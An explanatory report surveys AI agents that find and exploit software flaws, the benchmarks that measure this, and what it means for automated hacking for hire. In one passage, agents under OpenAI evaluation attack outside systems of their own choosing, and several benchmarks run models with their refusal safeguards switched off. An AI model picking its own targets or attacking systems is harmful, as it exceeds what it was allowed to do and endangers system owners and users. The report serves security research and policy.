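# AI systems that find and exploit software flaws, and whether hacking for hire will be automated

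## Software flaws, exploits and AI agents

Hacking for hire is the business of breaking into accounts or computer systems for a paying client who chooses the target. It has so far depended on skilled people. Since 2024, AI systems have found previously unknown flaws in real software, and some have attacked computers with little human direction. Some people conclude that break-ins will become a cheap automated service that customers can use without any skill.

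### Flaws, exploits and patches

A public library might let readers look up their loans online. A reader logs in, types a card number and sees a list of books. The program checks that the reader has logged in, but its programmers forgot to make it check that the card number is the reader's own. Anyone with a library card can therefore read a neighbour's list without crashing the program or alerting the librarians.

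The missing check is a vulnerability, or flaw, which is a mistake in software that lets someone make it do something its owner did not permit. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists more than a dozen official definitions of *vulnerability* in its glossary, and one is close to this: a mistake in software that allows or causes unintended behaviour. An exploit is a working procedure or program that uses a vulnerability. In the library, the exploit is simply typing the neighbour's number. An exploit for a web browser or an operating system can take an expert weeks to develop, and nobody ever develops one for many flaws. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. In the library, the patch is a single added check.

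A zero-day is a vulnerability with no public fix yet, or an attack that exploits such a vulnerability. (NIST's definition in *zero day attack* is a little narrower, covering only attacks on previously unknown flaws.) An n-day is a vulnerability that is already public, usually with a fix, but remains open wherever nobody has installed that fix. Most disclosed flaws get a number in a public catalogue called CVE, so that people know they are discussing the same flaw. In *SoK*, a review of AI in vulnerability research, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) counted 304,028 CVE records published since 2018.

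### The life of one flaw

Suppose that three volunteers maintain the library program and four thousand libraries run it. The missing check has been in the code for years when a researcher notices it on 1 March. An attacker who found it earlier could have been reading loan records since then, and no update would have helped because none existed. Such zero-day attacks lasted 312 days on average before the flaw became public, according to older research that Lbath and colleagues cite.

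The researcher reports the flaw to the volunteers privately. Projects differ in what a report should contain. For the Linux kernel, it should include the affected versions, a description of the problem and a way for developers to reproduce it, according to the kernel documentation's *Security bugs*. The researcher also customarily sets a date, often 90 days away, after which the details become public whether or not a fix exists. This arrangement, called coordinated disclosure, gives the volunteers time to fix the flaw and a reason not to delay.

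During those 90 days an attacker can still find the flaw independently or learn of it through a leak. Coordinated disclosure depends on independent discovery being rare. Lbath and colleagues quote a 2017 estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days in a year, or roughly 1.4% in 90 days. Most people would accept that risk to get a proper fix. But the estimate predates AI systems that search code, and it is probably much too low if many people run similar systems over the same program.

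On 20 April the volunteers release a patch. It protects the libraries that install it, but the change to the code also shows where the mistake was, so an attacker who didn't know about the flaw can now work backwards from the fix. Silvanovich (2026), writing in *Policy and Disclosure* for Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws, says AI has cut the time this takes so far that zero delay between patch and exploitation is a reasonable, if imperfect, model of attackers. That describes what attackers can now do, but when Lbath and colleagues measured the delay between disclosure and known attacks in public records, they found no noticeable shortening by autumn 2026.

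Libraries then have to install the fix. One updates overnight, another waits for the technician who visits once a month, and a third bought the program as part of a larger package whose supplier has not yet added the fix. Security people call the wait between a fix and its installation the patch gap. Willis (2025), also of Project Zero, uses "upstream patch gap" for the earlier delay, when the original maker has a fix but the suppliers who build on its work have not passed it on. Willis points out that nothing is fixed for the user until the update is on the device. Research covered in Lbath and colleagues' review found that a patch for ordinary client software can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines in companies. During those months, anyone who reads the CVE record knows that libraries that have not updated may still be open to attack.

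Installing a patch may not fully protect a system. In one study of 4,080 security fixes, cited in the same review, about 7% did not fully remove the vulnerability. A patch also does not keep out an intruder who broke in before it was installed and set up another way in.

In practice these steps do not always come in order. In October 2026 the makers of PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, faced two serious flaws known as PHP2Shell. The Hacker News reported that researchers at Wiz, Calif and OpenAI had found them. Lbath and colleagues note that three parties reported the same flaw within six weeks, which seems unlikely given the 5.7% estimate. Disclosure was planned for 22 October, but details leaked on the 20th and the PHP team published its fixes on the 21st. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts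 to 17 October and the start of mass activity to shortly after the patches. Attackers thus used the flaws as zero-days for four days and as n-days afterwards. A week after the fix, *PHP2Shell flaws exploited* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had confirmed attacks on both flaws and set government agencies a deadline to act.

Several organisations have begun to change their disclosure rules in response. Under the Linux kernel documentation, anyone who finds a bug with AI help now "must treat it as public", because in the security team's experience other researchers tend to find the same bug at the same time. Project Zero has allowed 90 days for a fix plus 30 for users to install it; it will move to a 60-day window in February 2027 and a 30-day window in January 2028 (Arghire, 2026, *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*). From January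 2027, the AI company Anthropic will allow 30 days for the more serious flaws that its Claude models find and 45 days for the rest (Anthropic, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*).

The two companies disagree about whether to withhold technical details after a patch is released. Anthropic will generally withhold full details for another 30 days to give users time to update. Silvanovich considers such a wait meaningless when attackers can read the patch, and thinks it creates a false sense of secrecy. That argument is stronger when the attackers are capable. The delay may still slow attackers who can't work out the flaw from the patch, and how many of them remain depends on who has access to good AI systems.

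### The stages of an intrusion

An intrusion is a campaign against a person or organization that runs a program, and exploiting a flaw, or weakness, in that program is only one possible part of it. The attacker first chooses a target, then gets in through a software flaw, a stolen password or an employee fooled by a fake email. The first computer reached is rarely the valuable one, so the attacker moves further, looking for accounts with more authority and machines that hold important data. The attacker then copies the data or locks the owner out of it. Finally, somebody has to turn the result into money, for example by demanding a ransom or selling what was taken.

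Hacking for hire changes both ends of this sequence because the client names the target and pays the hacker, who doesn't need to find a buyer or bargain with a victim. But a hired hacker has to get into one particular mailbox or company, whereas a criminal who will accept any victim can skip the well-defended ones. An automated system that breaks into a few targets in every hundred would therefore work very well for that criminal but fail most of a hired hacker's clients.

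### Agents, chatbots and older tools

The systems in this report are mostly AI agents. A simple chatbot answers a question and leaves any further action to the person who asked. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 100 papers, describes an agent as a language model in a loop. The agent observes the current state of a task, selects an action, carries it out with a tool and reasons over the result before choosing the next step. The loop may repeat many times before the agent produces a final output. The software around the model, often called a scaffold or harness, supplies the tools and records what the agent has already tried.

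Given the library program, a chatbot might say that the loans page looks suspicious. An agent could read the rest of the code to see whether the check happens elsewhere, set up a private copy of the program with two invented readers, and test the suspected flaw on them. Depending on the result, it could then write a report or drop the idea. Nie and colleagues warn that authors use "agent" loosely, for anything from one model with a single tool to a team of models with separate roles.

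Automation in this field is much older than language models. A vulnerability scanner compares systems with a list of known problems. According to *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), such tools "execute predefined patterns or searches". A static analyser examines code without running it and flags suspicious constructions. A fuzzer repeatedly runs a program on strange or malformed input and records what makes it crash. These tools are fast and can run continuously, but they produce many false alarms, and as Lbath and colleagues note, experts still have to sort the alarms, prove that a flaw is real and repair it. An ordinary fuzzer would also probably miss the library's flaw, because the program does not crash when it shows the wrong person's books. Finding the mistake requires understanding that a list of loans is private, and a language model can apply that kind of understanding to code.

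### Measuring autonomy and correctness

Reports that an AI system "found" a flaw can involve very different amounts of human work. A person may have chosen the file, asked the question and discarded many wrong answers, or may have started the system and done nothing more. To distinguish such cases, Lbath and colleagues rate autonomy on a scale from A0 to A5, modelled on the levels of driving automation. They define each level by how much of the work is left to a person.

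| Level | What the system does | What remains for a person |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Nothing | The whole task |
| A1 | Gives advice | Every action |
| A2 | Carries out specific steps | Deciding on each step |
| A3 | Plans and runs the whole task | Preparing each target, or helping when the system gets stuck |
| A4 | Completes the task on a given target | Choosing the target |
| A5 | Chooses its own targets, works on many of them over long periods and recovers from its own failures | Nothing in the task itself |

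The rating applies separately to each of four tasks: discovering a vulnerability, validating it (proving that it is real, sometimes with a working exploit), patching it, and checking the patch. A system can be rated A4 for discovery and lower for patching. Having a person check the results afterwards does not lower the rating, because without that check no one would know whether the results were right.

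Correctness has its own scale because a system can work entirely alone and still produce mostly wrong results. The scale measures the share of delivered results that hold up when the software's maintainer, its vendor or an independent reviewer examines them. At C0 most results fail, and the autonomy level does not count. At C1 most hold up, but each still needs checking. At C2 they hold up as often as an expert's, or about nine times in ten if nobody has published an expert rate. C3 applies the same standard to code that experts and fuzzers had already examined for years. For example, if an agent worked unaided on a given program and submitted 200 reports, it would be at C0 and earn no autonomy level if only 80 of them described real flaws. It would rate A4 at C1 with 130 real flaws, and A4 at C2 with 184.

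This measure doesn't count the flaws a system misses. Lbath and colleagues chose it because nobody knows how many flaws remain in real software, but anyone can check a report. An agent that reports only its surest findings may therefore score better than one that finds more flaws. The omission matters less for an attacker than for a defender, since one real flaw can be enough to get in.

The authors also record who could use each system and whether the evidence comes from the developer alone or from an independent party. Access ranges from people inside a single laboratory to anyone at all, in the case of open-weight models, which can be downloaded and run outside the developer's monitoring. AI agents did much of the collecting and scoring. When two of the authors independently scored 16 combinations of task and access, they matched the agents' autonomy level in only 10. They then made the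 scoring rules more precise and had the agents score everything again. This time they agreed with the agents' highest level in 15 of 16, but they were reviewing the agents' answers rather than scoring from scratch. A one-level gap between two systems is therefore weaker evidence of a real difference than a two-level gap.

Other scales exist, but their levels do not correspond to these. *Cybersecurity AI* also uses levels from 0 to 5, but its top level requires a system to handle every security task in all conditions, which its author thought might remain theoretical. A5 requires much less. An agent reaches A5 for discovery if it picks its own targets and finds real flaws in them, even if it can do nothing else.

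### From finding flaws to selling break-ins

The A0 to A5 scale ends at proof that a vulnerability is real. Lbath and colleagues leave out what an attacker does next, deceiving people, and exploiting badly configured networks, because none of these has a comparable test of correctness. The forecast of automated hacking for hire goes much further and consists of five claims: AI systems find flaws in software that people actually use; they turn those flaws into working exploits; they carry out whole intrusions at low cost; criminals gain access to systems this capable; and somebody sells the result as a service to customers who could not do the work themselves.

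The first claim matters less to the conclusion than its position suggests. An attacker with stolen passwords, or with reliable exploits for n-days that many organisations have not patched, does not need to find new flaws, so a service could appear even if AI were poor at finding zero-days. Even if AI were good at finding them, that would not produce a service if agents could not find their way around real networks, or if the remaining human work cost as much as hiring a hacker does now.

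## How AI systems find unknown flaws, and how often they are right

An AI agent looks for flaws much as a human researcher does. It reads the code or probes a running program, identifies a possible flaw, and tests whether it is real. Language models could flag suspicious code well before agents could run such tests, but these reports were of little use to maintainers because most of them were wrong.

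### From suspicion to proof

*No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Mei and colleagues, 2026) describes using agents to find flaws in operating systems, device drivers, firmware and web applications. The agent first surveys the target to learn where outside data enters and which third-party libraries it contains. It then narrows the search to likely kinds of flaw, proposes specific flaws and tests each one. People or other agents report, analyse or patch the flaws that pass.

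The test depends on the kind of flaw. To catch memory errors, developers can build the program with extra checks that stop it as soon as it accesses memory it should not. A missing permission check causes no crash, so the agent has to work out what the program ought to allow and write a test for that. In the library example, the test is to log in as one invented reader and ask to see another's loans. Bajaj and colleagues think agents are well suited to finding these flaws, because each application needs its own tests, which people have had to write by hand.

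Agents' findings are unreliable without testing. When the same researchers used agents on Windows drivers, most of the suspected flaws were false. The researchers had the agents check their suspicions with a tool that calculates whether any input could reach the suspect code and cause the fault. This removed many false alarms, such as those where the agent had overlooked a safety check elsewhere in the program. In another case, an agent reported that a device used blank encryption keys for its Bluetooth connection. The researchers pressed it to test the claim, and it withdrew the finding after recorded radio traffic showed that the device never ran the code in question. Some of these tests still needed human help. In the Bluetooth case, the agent asked the researchers to buy a Bluetooth recorder and suggested brands and models.

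Some designs split the work among several agents. *Co-RedTeam* (He, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent proposes flaws and must cite the file and line for each. A second agent tries to reject them. Other agents then plan a test, run it in an isolated environment and study the result, repeating these steps until they reproduce the flaw or give up. On benchmark tasks, the system exploited more than 60% of the flaws but detected only about 20%, so confirming a flaw was easier for it than finding one.

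XBOW, a company that sells an AI agent for testing websites, also relies on separate checks, which it calls validators. Some use a language model and others are ordinary programs. For example, a validator opens a web page in a browser to check whether it will run an intruder's script. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads the work, has argued for checks that do not depend on AI. In NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, he gives reasons "not to trust language models when they tell you there's a vulnerability".

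An AI agent's report of a flaw can be wrong even when its demonstration works. Agents run by Bajaj and colleagues reported more than 200 flaws in about 25 web applications, after testing a demonstration of each on a local copy. A second group of agents halved the list by keeping only flaws that a remote attacker could use. People who reviewed the remaining reports still found many false alarms. Some flaws existed only in the test copy, not in the application as its owner runs it. In other cases, an agent reported behavior that the owner intended, such as one user being able to see another's data.

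### From fuzzing to Mythos Preview

Fuzzers could prove that a flaw existed long before language models, since a crash shows that something is wrong. Their main weakness is that they fail to reach many flaws. Google's fuzzer has run against the Linux kernel continuously since 2016, yet for more than four years it missed a flaw that appears only when two separate operations overlap at exactly the wrong moment. Fuzzers of this type concentrate on inputs that reach new code, and an input that almost gets the timing right doesn't reach any. When Bajaj and colleagues used an agent to pick out the related parts of the kernel and direct the fuzzer at them, the fuzzer triggered the flaw. Their AI-assisted work on the kernel produced about 200 distinct crashes, and more than 20 of the bugs have CVE numbers so far.

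Researchers have also long aimed to automate the whole sequence from finding a flaw to fixing it. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. For eleven hours, seven systems competed without human help to find flaws in unfamiliar programs, prove them with working exploits and patch their own copies. They combined fuzzing with symbolic execution, which treats a program's input as an unknown and solves for values that lead to a chosen part of the code. Mayhem, built by the company ForAllSecure, won the final. In the qualifying round a year earlier, the teams had together found flaws in 99 of 131 programs. But the organisers had written the programs for the contest, to run on a much simplified operating system, so these results were weak evidence of how well the systems would work on ordinary software.

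Google's Big Sleep uses a language model to search real code for flaws. The model has a code browser, a way to run programs, and a debugger, which shows what a program is doing at each step. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) reports that in 2024 Big Sleep found a memory flaw in SQLite, a widely used database, that extensive fuzzing had missed. By the end of October 2026, Big Sleep had reported 87 flaws, and the owners of the code had fixed 82 of them, according to Lbath and colleagues' review.

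DARPA's second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, ended in August 2025. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source projects, and the competing systems had to find, prove and patch them unaided. The early entries relied mainly on older techniques because the language models were still weak. Bajaj and colleagues write that the systems used AI much more by the final. The systems found most of the planted flaws and 18 real ones.

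Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited it to selected partners. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) calls it a general-purpose language model that is "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". The software around it maps a codebase, starts multiple agents to scan it, sorts their findings and writes reports. Anthropic's May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes using the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 23,019 suspected flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. About 50 partner organisations also used it on their own software and found more than ten thousand high or critical flaws. Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one release of the Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two releases earlier with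 an older Claude model.

The 23,019 findings are not comparable with DARPA's 18 or Big Sleep's 87, because no outside party had checked most of them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) calls such findings "candidates", meaning every distinct crash or suspected flaw before anyone sorts them. A useful count also shows how many findings somebody checked and how many of those were real.

### How often the reports hold up

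Three results come with such figures, though different parties did the checking.

| System | Findings judged | Share that held up | Who judged them |
|---|---|---|---|
| XBOW, June 2025 | 886 | 72%, or 49% without duplicates | The organisations whose systems XBOW tested |
| Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 1,752 | 90.6% | Six security firms and, in a few cases, Anthropic |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro with published software, October 2026 | Roughly 100 over two runs | 94.5% | The researchers' own checking process |

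XBOW sent about 1,060 reports through HackerOne, a platform on which organisations invite outsiders to look for flaws in their systems. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* says the organisations had fixed 130 of the flaws and accepted another 303. They marked 208 reports as duplicates, 209 as merely informative and 36 as not applicable, and had yet to decide on most of the rest. The 72% that Lbath and colleagues give fits these numbers only if duplicates count as genuine. Counting them is a reasonable way to judge correctness, because a duplicate usually describes a real flaw that somebody else reported earlier. A better measure of how often the agent found something new is the share of flaws fixed or accepted, which is 433 of the 886 reports in these five categories, or 49%. XBOW's staff reviewed every report before sending it, so both percentages reflect the agent and human reviewers together. The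 company also states that the organisations confirmed every submission, which does not fit its own breakdown.

The Mythos figure is based on more evidence. Assessors checked 1,752 of the 6,202 findings that the model had rated high or critical, and 1,587 were real. This rate does not cover the nearly 17,000 findings that the model considered less serious. The assessors agreed that the flaw was high or critical in 1,094 cases, or 62.4%, so the model often overstated severity. Anthropic multiplied that share by the 6,202 and projected nearly 3,900 serious flaws. The projection is reliable only if the remaining findings resemble those already assessed, and Anthropic does not explain how it chose which to assess first.

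Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust counts whose details it would not release, and found it strange that almost none of the flaws had patches. Anthropic answers that publishing details before a fix would put users at risk, and that many of the reports were still within the 90-day disclosure window. This still left outsiders unable to check most of the findings. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629. No outside firm had reviewed 3,216 of the 5,087, according to Lbath and colleagues' review. The security company VulnCheck examined the findings Anthropic had made public and counted 18 flaws that were real but already known, because somebody had patched them before Anthropic reported them.

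The 94.5% comes from a much smaller test. Galea Curmi and Wilde ran 24 combinations of model and agent software on about 150 files from one production program, whose flaws had not yet been published. Each model investigated the files, then judged its own findings again in a separate session. A model from a different family reviewed the findings that survived, and the researchers' pipeline tried to demonstrate each flaw. The best result came from one version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, with only 5.5% of surviving reports wrong or unresolved. The worst result was 34.5%, and an earlier version of the same DeepSeek model had 26.3%. The program's maintainers did not judge the findings, and Galea Curmi and Wilde note that maintainers might regard some of them as acceptable risks. The test shows that a freely downloadable model can be very precise on one program, but its precision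 will probably be lower on the next, because this result was chosen as the best of 24.

### The complaint that AI reports are noise

Many maintainers formed their opinion of AI from reports that were plainly wrong. The best-known case is curl, a small data-transfer program built into a vast range of other software. Only about 5% of the reports it received in 2025 were valid, according to Lbath and colleagues. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, complained publicly about AI "slop" and in January 2026 announced the end of curl's bug bounty, which paid for valid reports. By October 2026 he was describing a high volume of high-quality reports, although most of the flaws were of low or medium severity.

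The 5% covers all reports sent to curl that year, including those written without AI, and Lbath and colleagues give no comparable percentage for 2026. Better AI systems may not be the only cause of the improvement, since ending the payments may have discouraged people who sent in whatever a chatbot told them. Still, Stenberg had good reason to be sceptical, so his change of view is good evidence that the reports improved. At wolfSSL, a cryptography library, the share of confirmed reports reached 97%.

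If 5% of reports are correct, a volunteer maintainer reads about twenty to find one real flaw, whereas at 90%, nine in ten are worth reading. Anybody can still send a maintainer an untested answer from a chatbot, so the complaint remains fair about careless use. It is a weak argument about what attackers can do, because an attacker tests findings privately and discards the failures, so false alarms waste only computing time and some effort.

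### When agents reached each level of autonomy

Lbath and colleagues tried to rate the evidence on one scale. They collected 53,057 sources, including papers, company reports and maintainers' accounts, and used AI agents to pick out those that reported relevant results. The agents read the 1,100 most important in full and had to support each rating with a quotation, and a program checked whether the quotation appeared in the source. For each task, one agent argued for higher ratings, another argued for lower ones, and a third decided between them without knowing which was which. Two of the researchers reviewed the resulting list of 128 dated steps. The study's main conclusions are based on the 85 steps backed by direct evidence from real software.

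The table lists the steps for finding flaws. The A number is the level of autonomy, and the C number is the level of correctness. The highest correctness level, C3, means expert-level results on code that has already been examined for years.

| Date | Rating | What set it |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | A2, C1 | Models carried out single steps in processes that people had designed |
| October 2024 | A3, C1 | An agent that planned the whole search found new flaws |
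| May 2025 | A3, C2 | Maintainers confirmed or fixed 94% of the bugs reported by an agent called RepoAudit |
| June 2025 | A4, C1 | XBOW's results on HackerOne |
| August 2025 | A4, C2 | An agent for Android apps confirmed 97% of the new flaws it reported |
| May 2026 | A4, C3 | The assessment of Mythos Preview's findings |
| July 2026 | A5, C1 | Agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked outside systems of their own choosing |

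Agents could therefore find real flaws in a given program without help by the summer of 2025, well before Mythos Preview. They could also patch flaws by October 2025, when a Google agent called CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects. Patching reached expert correctness only in September 2026, in an OpenAI system whose users later reversed 0.53% of its fixes. Open-weight models reached A4 and C2 for finding flaws in October 2026, but that rating is based only on the one program that Galea Curmi and Wilde tested.

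The broad sequence does not depend on any one company's claims. When Lbath and colleagues excluded results that only the developer had confirmed, the date for unaided discovery moved from June to August 2025. Excluding them also addresses the doubt about XBOW, whose own staff had checked its reports.

Individual ratings are less certain. Companies are more likely to publish successes than failures, and the dates show when evidence appeared, so a laboratory may have had a capability earlier. For 25 steps, no source gave a rate of correct results, so the category was based on other signs, such as merged fixes. The scoring agents were Claude models, and some of the evidence was about Claude. The C3 rating counts as independently confirmed because outside firms judged the findings, but all the sources listed for it are Anthropic's own pages. Mozilla's account of its work on Firefox also supports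 C3, but only at A3.

### The flaws that agents miss

All these percentages leave out the flaws that agents missed, since nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a real program. Researchers can count misses if they plant the flaws themselves, as DARPA did, but a planted flaw may be easier or harder to find than an accidental one. They can also test agents on flaws that are already public. Galea Curmi and Wilde gave four models 21 files that each contained a known flaw. With extra information about how the code fitted together, the best model found 19 of the flaws and the weakest found 5. However, giving the models the right files removed much of the search, and their training data may have included descriptions of these flaws.

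Another approach is to pool the findings of many systems. In the main experiment, the 24 combinations, each run twice, together found 265 distinct security flaws. The most productive combination found 160, or 60.4%. The DeepSeek setup with the 94.5% rate found about 50 in an average run, or 19%, so its reports were very reliable but it missed most of the flaws the others found. Some of these misses came from the filtering that makes reports reliable, because the models threw out about one in ten of the genuine defects they had found when they reviewed their own work.

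The pool is also incomplete. Later checks confirmed 65 more defects, not all of them necessarily security flaws, that none of the main runs had reported. Statisticians sometimes estimate a hidden total from the overlap between separate searches, as ecologists estimate a fish population by tagging some fish and counting how many turn up in the next catch. The method assumes that a flaw found by one search is no more likely than the others to be found by another search. AI systems tend to find the same easy flaws, so their results overlap more and the method would underestimate the total.

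A scan that finds nothing is weak evidence that a program is safe. Of the 265 flaws, 38 were found by only one model, and a second run of the same model usually found some that the first had missed. An attacker who uses a different model, or runs the same one again, may find a flaw that the owner's scan missed.

### Flawed cryptographic software and weak algorithms

AI systems find some flaws in encryption software. Anthropic reported in May that Mythos Preview had found one in wolfSSL that would let an attacker forge certificates, which browsers use to recognise a bank's real website. That was a mistake in one library, and a patch has removed it. A weakness in the mathematics of an algorithm, however, affects every program that uses the algorithm, even those written without mistakes. In 2022, for example, the cryptographers Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, a candidate for a US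 encryption standard meant to resist quantum computers. The lasting remedy for a broken algorithm is to replace it in every program that uses it.

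## From a known flaw to a working attack

Some flaws take no skill to exploit once somebody has found them. In the library program, typing a neighbour's card number is enough. Mistakes in how a program handles memory are usually much harder to exploit, and most tests of how well AI systems write exploits use these mistakes.

### Why a crash is not control

Suppose the library program reserves a small space in memory for a card number but never checks how long the number is. A number that is too long then overwrites whatever the program keeps next to that space. Usually the program crashes and the catalogue stays offline until somebody restarts it, but the attacker has not read or changed any records. To gain control, the attacker has to damage the memory so precisely that the program keeps running and follows the attacker's instructions.

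Software makers have spent decades making that harder. Operating systems load a program at a random place in memory each time it runs, so an attacker can't know in advance where anything is. Programs can keep a secret value next to important data and stop if that value changes. Browsers run code from websites in a sandbox, which separates the code from the rest of the computer. An attacker who defeats one of these protections still has to get past the others, and may need a second flaw to do so.

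### Early tests

In 2024 researchers at the University of Illinois tested AI agents on 15 n-days. Without human help, their GPT-4 agent exploited 13 of the flaws (87%) when it had the public description of each one, but only one when it didn't. Critics objected that 15 flaws were too few to represent software in general, and that working exploits for many of them were already online, where an agent with web access could find them. The study was good evidence that GPT-4 could act on a description, but much weaker evidence that it could devise an exploit itself.

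A broader test in 2025 had less impressive results. The security company Forescout tried 50 models, and 93% of them failed to develop an exploit, according to Black Hat Middle East and Africa's *Have AI agents moved from assistants to autonomous hackers?* Even the best models needed a lot of human help. When Forescout repeated the test in 2026, half the models produced a simple exploit on their own, and two of them, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, also produced a harder one.

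Forescout changed its method between 2025 and 2026. In 2025, a person asked a chatbot for advice and had to work out the next step by hand. In 2026, the models ran as agents inside a programming tool, where they could execute commands and use analysis software. Some of the improvement comes from the tools, but the two results do not show how much. Attackers can use the same tools, so the 2026 figure is the better guide to what these models can do in practice.

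In Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research*, Rik Ferguson of Forescout described the models as "exceeding human capability", partly because they had found a flaw in code that Forescout's own analysts had already examined. Finding that flaw was a real achievement, but half of the models failed even the simple exploit-writing task.

### Benchmarks built from real flaws

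Newer tests use many more flaws and check the exploits automatically. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 898 flaws from ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. For each flaw, the agent received the source code, a description and an input that triggers the flaw, but not the patch. It had two hours to turn that input into an exploit that ran code on a test machine and fetched a secret from it. A second AI agent checked that the exploit used the intended flaw. People prepared the test machines but gave no help after that. The models' developers had switched off the safeguards that normally make a model refuse such work.

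Claude Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the 898 flaws, or 17%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exploited 120 and its predecessor, GPT-5.4, exploited 54. The other four models exploited at most 15 each. Computing for GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per attempt, or about $260 per working exploit when failed attempts are included.

The agents achieved these scores with the standard protections switched off. When Wang and colleagues tested them with the protections on, success rates fell substantially, though not to zero.

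*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) kept the protections on throughout. It covers 41 flaws in V8, and for each one the agent receives a short description and the patch but no input that triggers the flaw. The agent can take up to 300 steps per attempt. The test divides exploitation into 16 abilities, grouped in five stages, and a program checks each ability. For three of the models, the table shows the number of flaws on which each model reached each stage in at least one of three attempts.

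| Stage | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggers the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Gains some control inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| Gets past the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Runs code of its own choosing | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Most models could make the program misbehave, and several gained some control inside the sandbox, but only Mythos Preview regularly escaped it. Lee and Brumley doubt that more time would have helped the others much, because many failed attempts ended well before the 300-step limit. GPT-5.5 completed one exploit when run in OpenAI's own agent software instead of the common test software. Mythos Preview cost about $204 per attempt, or roughly $1,400 per flaw it fully exploited.

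In at least one case, Mythos Preview carried out an attack that specialists had thought impractical. Lee and the developer of an earlier exploit for the same flaw had privately discussed the technique and rejected it as too complicated, and nobody had published it for that flaw. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) adds that Mythos Preview's exploit worked almost every time, whereas the public ones depended partly on luck. Reliability matters to anyone who buys or uses exploits, since an attacker may get only one attempt.

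Models released since then have probably gone further. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, lists a score of 0.780 on ExploitBench for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. That score may average a model's progress through the stages, so it can't be compared directly with 18 full exploits out of 41. Lbath and colleagues note that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 also came close to Mythos Preview on a benchmark of browser flaws.

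Exploits are easier to build where such protections do not apply, as with smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. An exploit for a smart contract is a sequence of transactions that takes the money. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, gave several Claude models 12 contracts that thieves had robbed after the models' training data ended. The models had to both find and exploit the flaw in a simulation, with eight attempts at each contract. Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12 and took a simulated $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model. The dollar figure depends heavily on how much money a few of the contracts held, so the number of contracts exploited is a better measure of skill.

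### Why the scores differ from success in real attacks

A benchmark score does not measure the chance of breaking into a defended system. In the V8 test, the agent knew the exact version of the program and had a copy to practise on. Failed attempts did no harm there, but on a real server they might crash the program and alert its owner. Lee and Brumley did not test whether the exploits would work on a slightly different version or escape detection by security software. Cheng and colleagues explain that full control of V8 gives an attacker control of only a single browser tab. Taking over the rest of the computer would require further steps.

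Other features of the tests make attackers look weaker than they are. Wang and colleagues did not count exploits that relied on a different flaw from the intended one. This rule excluded 69 of the 226 cases in which Mythos Preview obtained the secret, though those exploits would have been just as useful to an attacker. Real attackers can also spend more than two hours and can help an agent that gets stuck. V8 is also among the best-defended programs in the world. Much other software is easier to attack, including programs like the library's, where exploiting the missing check doesn't require defeating any memory protection.

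A hired hacker's chance of success also depends on how many unpatched flaws the target has. If there is only one known flaw, the hacker has a 17% chance of getting a working exploit. If there are a dozen, each with an independent 17% chance, the hacker would get at least one exploit about nine times in ten. This calculation is idealised, because a model that fails on one flaw will often fail on similar ones, and the 17% was measured without the usual protections. But a target with many old flaws is still in much more danger than the rate for a single flaw suggests.

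### Exploits from published patches

A patch shows where the mistake was, so it gives an attacker some of the same help that these benchmarks give a model. If the source code is public, anyone can read the change. Otherwise, an attacker has to compare the old and new compiled programs, which lack the names and other helpful information found in source code.

Turning a known flaw into a working attack used to be slow work for specialists. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant patch. They also cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 n-days took a month or more to exploit. Many owners had installed the patch by then.

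Xiao and colleagues, who also work at Anthropic, measured how much AI shortens that work. They first tested models on 18 security patches for the part of Firefox that runs websites' code. For each patch, they gave the model the public code change, Mozilla's severity rating, and the versions of the program from before and after the fix. They removed the test Mozilla's programmers had written for the flaw and gave the model no internet access. Mythos Preview triggered 14 of the 18 flaws and built working exploits for 8.

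The first exploit took just under an hour, and the eighth was ready after about 12 hours. These times come from the fastest of three attempts at each flaw, so a single attempt would often take longer or fail. Claude Opus 4.8, a publicly available model that the researchers ran without its safeguards, built two exploits. Mozilla publishes code changes before it releases the updated browser, and the typical gap for these patches was 19 days. An attacker with a similar system could therefore have had an exploit more than two weeks before users could install the fix.

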